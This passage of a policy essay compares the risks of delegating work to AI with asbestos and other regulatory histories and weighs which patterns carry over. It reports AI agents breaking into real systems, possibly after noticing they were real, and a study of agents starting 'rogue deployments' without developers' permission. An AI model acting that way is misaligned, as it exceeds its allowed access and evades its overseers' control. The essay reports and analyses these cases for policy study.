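AI use also has no obvious dose. An inspector can measure the dust in a factory, and a regulator can limit benzene to 1 ppm. But two students who each spend an hour a day with a chatbot may use it very differently, one asking for hints and the other copying answers. In the Turkish experiment, that difference largely determined whether students learned less. A limit on hours would therefore work poorly as an exposure limit. It would make more sense to measure what people can still do unaided.

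Tests of AI systems have a related weakness. Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research no longer distinguish between its strongest models, because the models score close to the maximum. These tests are a poor baseline because they stop measuring differences as the models become more powerful.

### The claim that a new version has fixed it

Because asbestos diseases took decades to appear, companies could always say that their factories had since improved. AI companies can make a similar claim because their products change every few months. The examinations in the Polish study took place in 2021 and 2022, but the results appeared in 2025. By then, any supplier of detection software could have truthfully said that it had a newer version.

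Sometimes a change does solve the problem, as when a developer corrects a faulty internet connection and checks that it is closed. But an explanation that identifies one fault can leave out others. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the US Congress in a letter that its models' break-ins were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", and later retreated from that position. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, has conceded that it could have handled the letter better. The misconfiguration explains how the models reached real systems, but not whether they noticed signs that the systems were real and carried on anyway.

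A supplier's claim that its new software is more accurate does not show that doctors will keep their skills. The similar claim about asbestos was also weak, but cleaner factories did reduce the dust that workers breathed. Better software may make the loss of skill worse, because the fewer mistakes a system makes, the less practice its users get at catching them.

### Lock-in

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) gives an example of lock-in that is closer to AI than asbestos or CFCs are. Engineers designed the early internet for a small community whose members trusted each other. In 1988 a graduate student released a program meant to count connected machines, and within a day it had compromised 5 to 10 per cent of them. The weaknesses remained because too much depended on the original design by the time the internet became commercial.

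A company that stops using AI can manage without it only if someone still knows how to do the work. Suppose a firm stops hiring trainees for five years because AI does their tasks, and a trainee needs five years to become competent. If the firm then changes its mind, it will have a five-year gap in its staff that it cannot quickly fill by spending money.

There is little evidence yet of lock-in to AI delegation. The Norwegian doctors went back to working without the software and did about as well as before. Firms can also switch between several AI suppliers, so dependence on one product is weaker than it was for CFCs. The conditions for lock-in are developing, mainly through training and hiring, but for now the pattern carries over only partly.

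### No distinctive injury

Governments moved quickly on vinyl chloride because it caused a cancer that was otherwise very rare. None of the three harms from delegation has such a distinctive effect. A growth that a doctor misses looks the same whether or not the doctor has lost skill, and the patient may not fall ill for years. A fault that a reviewer approved with little checking looks like any other fault. If a government gradually stops depending on its citizens, there may be no patient or accident to investigate.

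A break-in by an AI agent, by contrast, leaves records and has an identifiable victim, and the agent usually belongs to a known company. Such incidents are therefore likely to attract attention first, and this seems to be happening. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI that assessed whether the companies' agents could start "rogue deployments", which means running without their developers' knowledge or permission. According to a summary in URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026), the study excluded indirect ways AI could undermine human control.

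It was reasonable to begin with the danger that was easier to define. But after regulators found four liver cancers at one factory, they paid too little attention to vinyl chloride's other effects. A government that has dealt with rogue agents could similarly neglect the other risks of delegation, believing it has already dealt with them.

### Where AI delegation differs

AI developers publicise some dangers of their own products, while Ethyl and the asbestos companies mostly did the opposite. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, credits Anthropic with disclosing alarming information that it did not have to, including a case in which unmonitored agents had access to sensitive resources. Such disclosures weaken the comparison with organised doubt, but the commercial motive remains, because a warning that a product may be dangerously powerful also advertises its power, and strict rules can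 favour large firms. Developers also have less reason to warn that customers rely on them too much, since their sales depend on that reliance. Anthropic's survey of its own engineers is a partial exception.

The public is already worried about AI, whereas few people in 1930 had heard of asbestosis. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (AP-NORC, 2026) reports that 64 per cent of US adults think AI is developing too fast and 8 per cent too slowly. However, general worry about AI may not help with a specific problem such as doctors losing skills, and the histories suggest that organised victims matter more than public opinion. Governments also do not always need public support to act. Bommasani and colleagues note that the United States required seat belts in new cars from 1968, yet 65 per cent of Americans still opposed laws making people wear them in 1984.

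People also choose to delegate, and they gain from it at once. A worker in an asbestos factory got a wage but no benefit from breathing dust, whereas a student with a chatbot finishes homework faster and a doctor using AI may find more growths. Restrictions would take away some of these benefits, so a government needs stronger evidence before it overrules individuals, as the statistician Bradford Hill thought it did for smokers. This argument is weaker when an employer chooses for its staff, and weakest for effects on institutions because, as Bommasani and colleagues point out, nobody can opt out of them.

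AI also changes within months, so a mistaken warning about a particular model may be refuted within a year, as happened with GPT-2. But governments also have less time to study a warning before the product is widely used.

Harm expansion may not recur with AI delegation. Scientists studied the same asbestos for a century and kept finding more diseases that it caused. If the list of harms linked to AI grows, researchers may have found harms that already existed, or developers may have released new products that cause new ones. An estimate of harm from a 2024 chatbot could be correct for that chatbot but too low for a 2026 agent.

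### Why the count of false positives does not transfer

Hansen and Tickner accepted only four of 88 complaints about needless regulation, but that count is very weak evidence about how often early limits on AI would prove needless. Most of the 88 cases concerned chemicals, food, drugs and other physical hazards, and regulators had usually needed fairly strong evidence before they could act. That requirement kept the count low, and it would be missing if a government acted on AI warnings before such evidence existed.

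In the earlier example of product testing, a second independent test cut the share of false warnings from 53 to 12 per cent. Many of the rules on the list of 88 had passed a similar second test. Today, a rule against delegating to AI would rest on one small study, an experiment in an artificial setting, or an argument from theory.

Nobody knows what share of AI warnings are true, either. Until someone tracks a full set of them from publication onward, it is sensible to judge each warning on its own evidence and to choose measures that do little damage if the warning proves false.

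### The verdicts

| Pattern | Condition that produced it | With AI delegation | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The producer holds the evidence | Outsiders lack access or money | Present, though some developers now admit evaluators | Carries over |
| No baseline for slow effects | A product spreads before anyone measures | Present in most occupations | Carries over |
| "The new version fixed it" | Conditions change before studies finish | Present, and stronger than before | Carries over |
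| No distinctive injury | The harm looks like ordinary bad luck | Present, except for break-ins and similar incidents | Carries over |
| Late discovery and late reports | Nobody looks, or nobody has to tell | Present, but the known gaps last months | Partly |
| Lock-in | Alternatives disappear and leaving is costly | Developing, with little direct evidence | Partly |
| Producers deny the hazard | Admitting it would cost sales | Developers publicise some dangers, but reliance less | Partly |
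| Harm expansion | Scientists study an unchanging product for longer | Absent, because the product changes | Does not |
| Limits on exposure | Inspectors can measure a dose | Absent | Does not |
| Few regulatory false positives | Regulators needed strong evidence first | Absent if governments act early | Does not |

These verdicts are judgements, and the ones on lock-in and late reports could change within a year or two. The patterns that carry over most clearly all concern how people find out about harm. A government would most like to know how large the harm is and how often warnings are right, but the patterns on those questions do not carry over.

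### How others have used the comparison

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) compares calls for more evidence on AI with the campaigns against tobacco and climate regulation. It asks readers to guess the sources of three quotations: a doctor's 1965 testimony to Congress about tobacco, a 1990 paper against action on climate change, and a 2024 letter by members of Congress opposing a Californian AI bill. The quotations do sound alike. But someone resisting a false alarm would also ask for evidence, so the resemblance cannot show whether the warnings about AI are well founded.

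Their criticism of the evidence is stronger. Developers disclose information selectively, researchers prefer what is easy to measure, and companies employ or fund many of the people who study AI. They single out a 2024 article in which Bommasani and others argued that policies imposing heavy commitments should meet a high standard of evidence. Five of its seventeen authors had industry affiliations that it did not list. Readers should have known about these ties, though they do not refute the article.

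The most useful part of the paper distinguishes substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, from process rules, which govern how they go about it, for example by making them register models, assess risks or report incidents. Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules produce the missing evidence. They list fifteen such measures and found that in February 2025 the British and American national governments each had only one fully in place, an AI institute. California and New York have since legislated for several others.

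This distinction removes much of the worry about false alarms, because a rule that mainly generates paperwork does little harm if the hazard turns out not to exist. But Casper and colleagues go too far when they treat the downside of registration as practically negligible. Britain's dust rules of 1931 were also cheap, and they left people believing that the problem was under control. Paperwork that nobody reads could have the same effect. Casper and colleagues propose making the documents public, with redactions, and letting courts compare one developer's precautions with another's. That gives companies a reason to take the documents seriously, but it also gives lawyers a reason to advise against writing down anything awkward that the law does not require.

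Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned the California report in September 2024, the month he vetoed the bill the letter had opposed. The report uses tobacco to argue for openness and oil to argue for independent checks. ExxonMobil's scientists projected global warming with 63 to 83 per cent accuracy, but the company publicly called such projections uncertain or speculative. The oil case is the closest parallel to the warning about institutions, because both rest on predictions rather than injuries. But that warning is harder to test, because scientists could check climate models against temperature records, and nobody has an equivalent record of how far governments depend on their citizens.

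The report does not suggest that AI companies share the motives of tobacco and oil companies, and it notes that many developers have called for transparency and published safety frameworks. It also covers three successes, more briefly: pesticide rules, building codes and seat belts. Its cases, like the European Environment Agency's, were chosen with their outcomes known, so they illustrate the report's advice better than they test it.

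Bommasani was a lead writer of both the 2024 article and the California report, and Fei-Fei Li and Percy Liang, two of the authors with unlisted affiliations, also worked on the report. The report still recommends whistleblower protection, outside evaluation and incident reporting, all of which are on Casper and colleagues' list. Apparently, people can agree on how to get more evidence even when they disagree about how strong it must be to justify restrictions.

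### The case against the comparison

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject the idea that AI needs exceptional precautions. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare it to electricity and the internet, which changed the world but took decades to spread because organisations had to adapt to them. They expect AI to spread slowly too, especially where mistakes are dangerous, and expect people to remain in control. They want governments to build resilience and reduce uncertainty, and to avoid drastic restrictions based on speculative risks. The Wildavskys proposed a similar approach to other hazards.

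Many people who share this view prefer to regulate uses of AI instead of the models. A health regulator can decide how doctors may use detection software, and a school authority can decide how students may use AI for homework. The venture capitalist Martin Casado would go beyond existing rules only once researchers have shown what AI adds to the risks of ordinary computer systems. Regulating uses seems right for two of the three warnings about delegation. Whether a doctor loses skill, for example, depends on how a hospital uses the software, and a rule for model developers would have little effect on that. The approach has much less to offer on the third warning, because no existing regulator is responsible for how AI affects a government's dependence on its citizens.

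In *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), Scott Alexander and the AI Futures Project dispute the timescale of *AI as Normal Technology*, arguing that people are already adopting AI much faster than earlier technologies, often without waiting for their institutions. Events at AI companies support them, such as the rapid rise in the share of Anthropic's research led by Claude. But AI companies are unusual employers, and a hospital may well take ten years to change as much.

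Slow adoption of AI would not be reassuring by itself. Asbestos spread over a century, which gave people plenty of time to learn, but for most of that time they did not measure anything. Resilience works when people can see that something has gone wrong. The histories therefore give the most support to the part of Narayanan and Kapoor's advice about reducing uncertainty.

Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, make the opposite case on timing. They argue that in a system where failures spread, acting early on little information can work better than acting late on a lot, as with closing borders at the start of a pandemic. This is true if the danger does spread that way, which is more obviously the case for a fault in a model that thousands of firms use than for the gradual loss of a skill. They also suggest that human checking may not keep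 up and that automated oversight may become necessary. Automated oversight could be the right answer to faulty models, but it would also mean more delegation.

Other critics object to historical analogies in general. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. Critics object that nuclear weapons are a narrow military technology controlled by governments, whereas AI has many uses and is hard to detect, and private companies lead its development. Hatz replies that researchers can still use an analogy to find concepts, recognize policies that have failed before and conceive of ambitious proposals, and that they also learn from working out why a nuclear policy would not work for AI.

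That defence is fair for an analogy used to raise questions, but it makes the analogy impossible to refute, because both similarities and differences count in its favour. An analogy used to predict what will happen, or to justify a restriction, has to meet the stricter test of shared conditions, and so does Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison with electricity.

### Measures the record would suggest

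The most urgent measure is to record what people can do without AI while some of them still work without it. Such studies have drawbacks, but these are small compared with the possible harm. A hospital whose doctors find adenomas in 28 per cent of examinations would need about 3,400 examinations before introducing the software, and another 3,400 without its help afterwards, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall to 25 per cent. If the software would have raised detection by 3 percentage points, about 100 patients in the second group would have adenomas that doctors missed but might have found with it. Testing doctors on recorded examinations would avoid this risk to patients, though doctors may look more carefully when they know they are being tested.

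Employers could also have staff do a share of the work without AI, to preserve their skills and to have something to compare the AI-assisted work with. Suppose AI cuts the time a task takes from an hour to half an hour. A team then needs 50 hours to do 100 tasks with AI, and 55 hours if it does ten of them without it, which is 10 per cent more time. That may be acceptable in a hospital or a power station but a waste of money in a firm that could easily hire people with the lost skills.

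If a government restricts delegation, it should make the limit easy to reverse, for example by setting an expiry date, starting with a few high-stakes uses, and requiring a fresh decision before renewal. These measures limit the damage from a false alarm, but a temporary rule gives firms a reason to wait instead of adapting, and another chance to lobby at each renewal. The rule should also state what evidence would tighten or lift it. Kolt and colleagues note that several existing frameworks can be revised but don't specify what information would lead to a revision. They see some merit in that flexibility, since nobody can anticipate everything. People can still dispute whether a stated trigger has been met, as happened when METR thought Anthropic might already have crossed its early warning threshold.

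Independent evaluators need data that companies would rather keep private. In May, METR (2026) found that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and it expected the company to revise the public version. Outside review can therefore improve what a company tells the public, even without new experiments. Sharing the data takes staff time and risks leaks, and published methods could help competitors move faster. A company could reduce the benefit to competitors by waiting a fixed period, perhaps a year, before releasing redacted evidence. The public would learn too late to influence decisions about that model, but could still judge whether the evaluators had been right.

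Incident reporting rules would have to require more than meeting the current deadlines. Developers could be obliged to search their records regularly and to tell the owner of any system that their agents entered. They should also report near misses, which are more common than disasters and so reveal weaknesses sooner. This would produce many trivial reports, which officials would have to pay someone to read, and some details would have to stay secret until the owner had repaired the system. If there are too many reports and officials use an AI system to read them, they will need to check a sample themselves.
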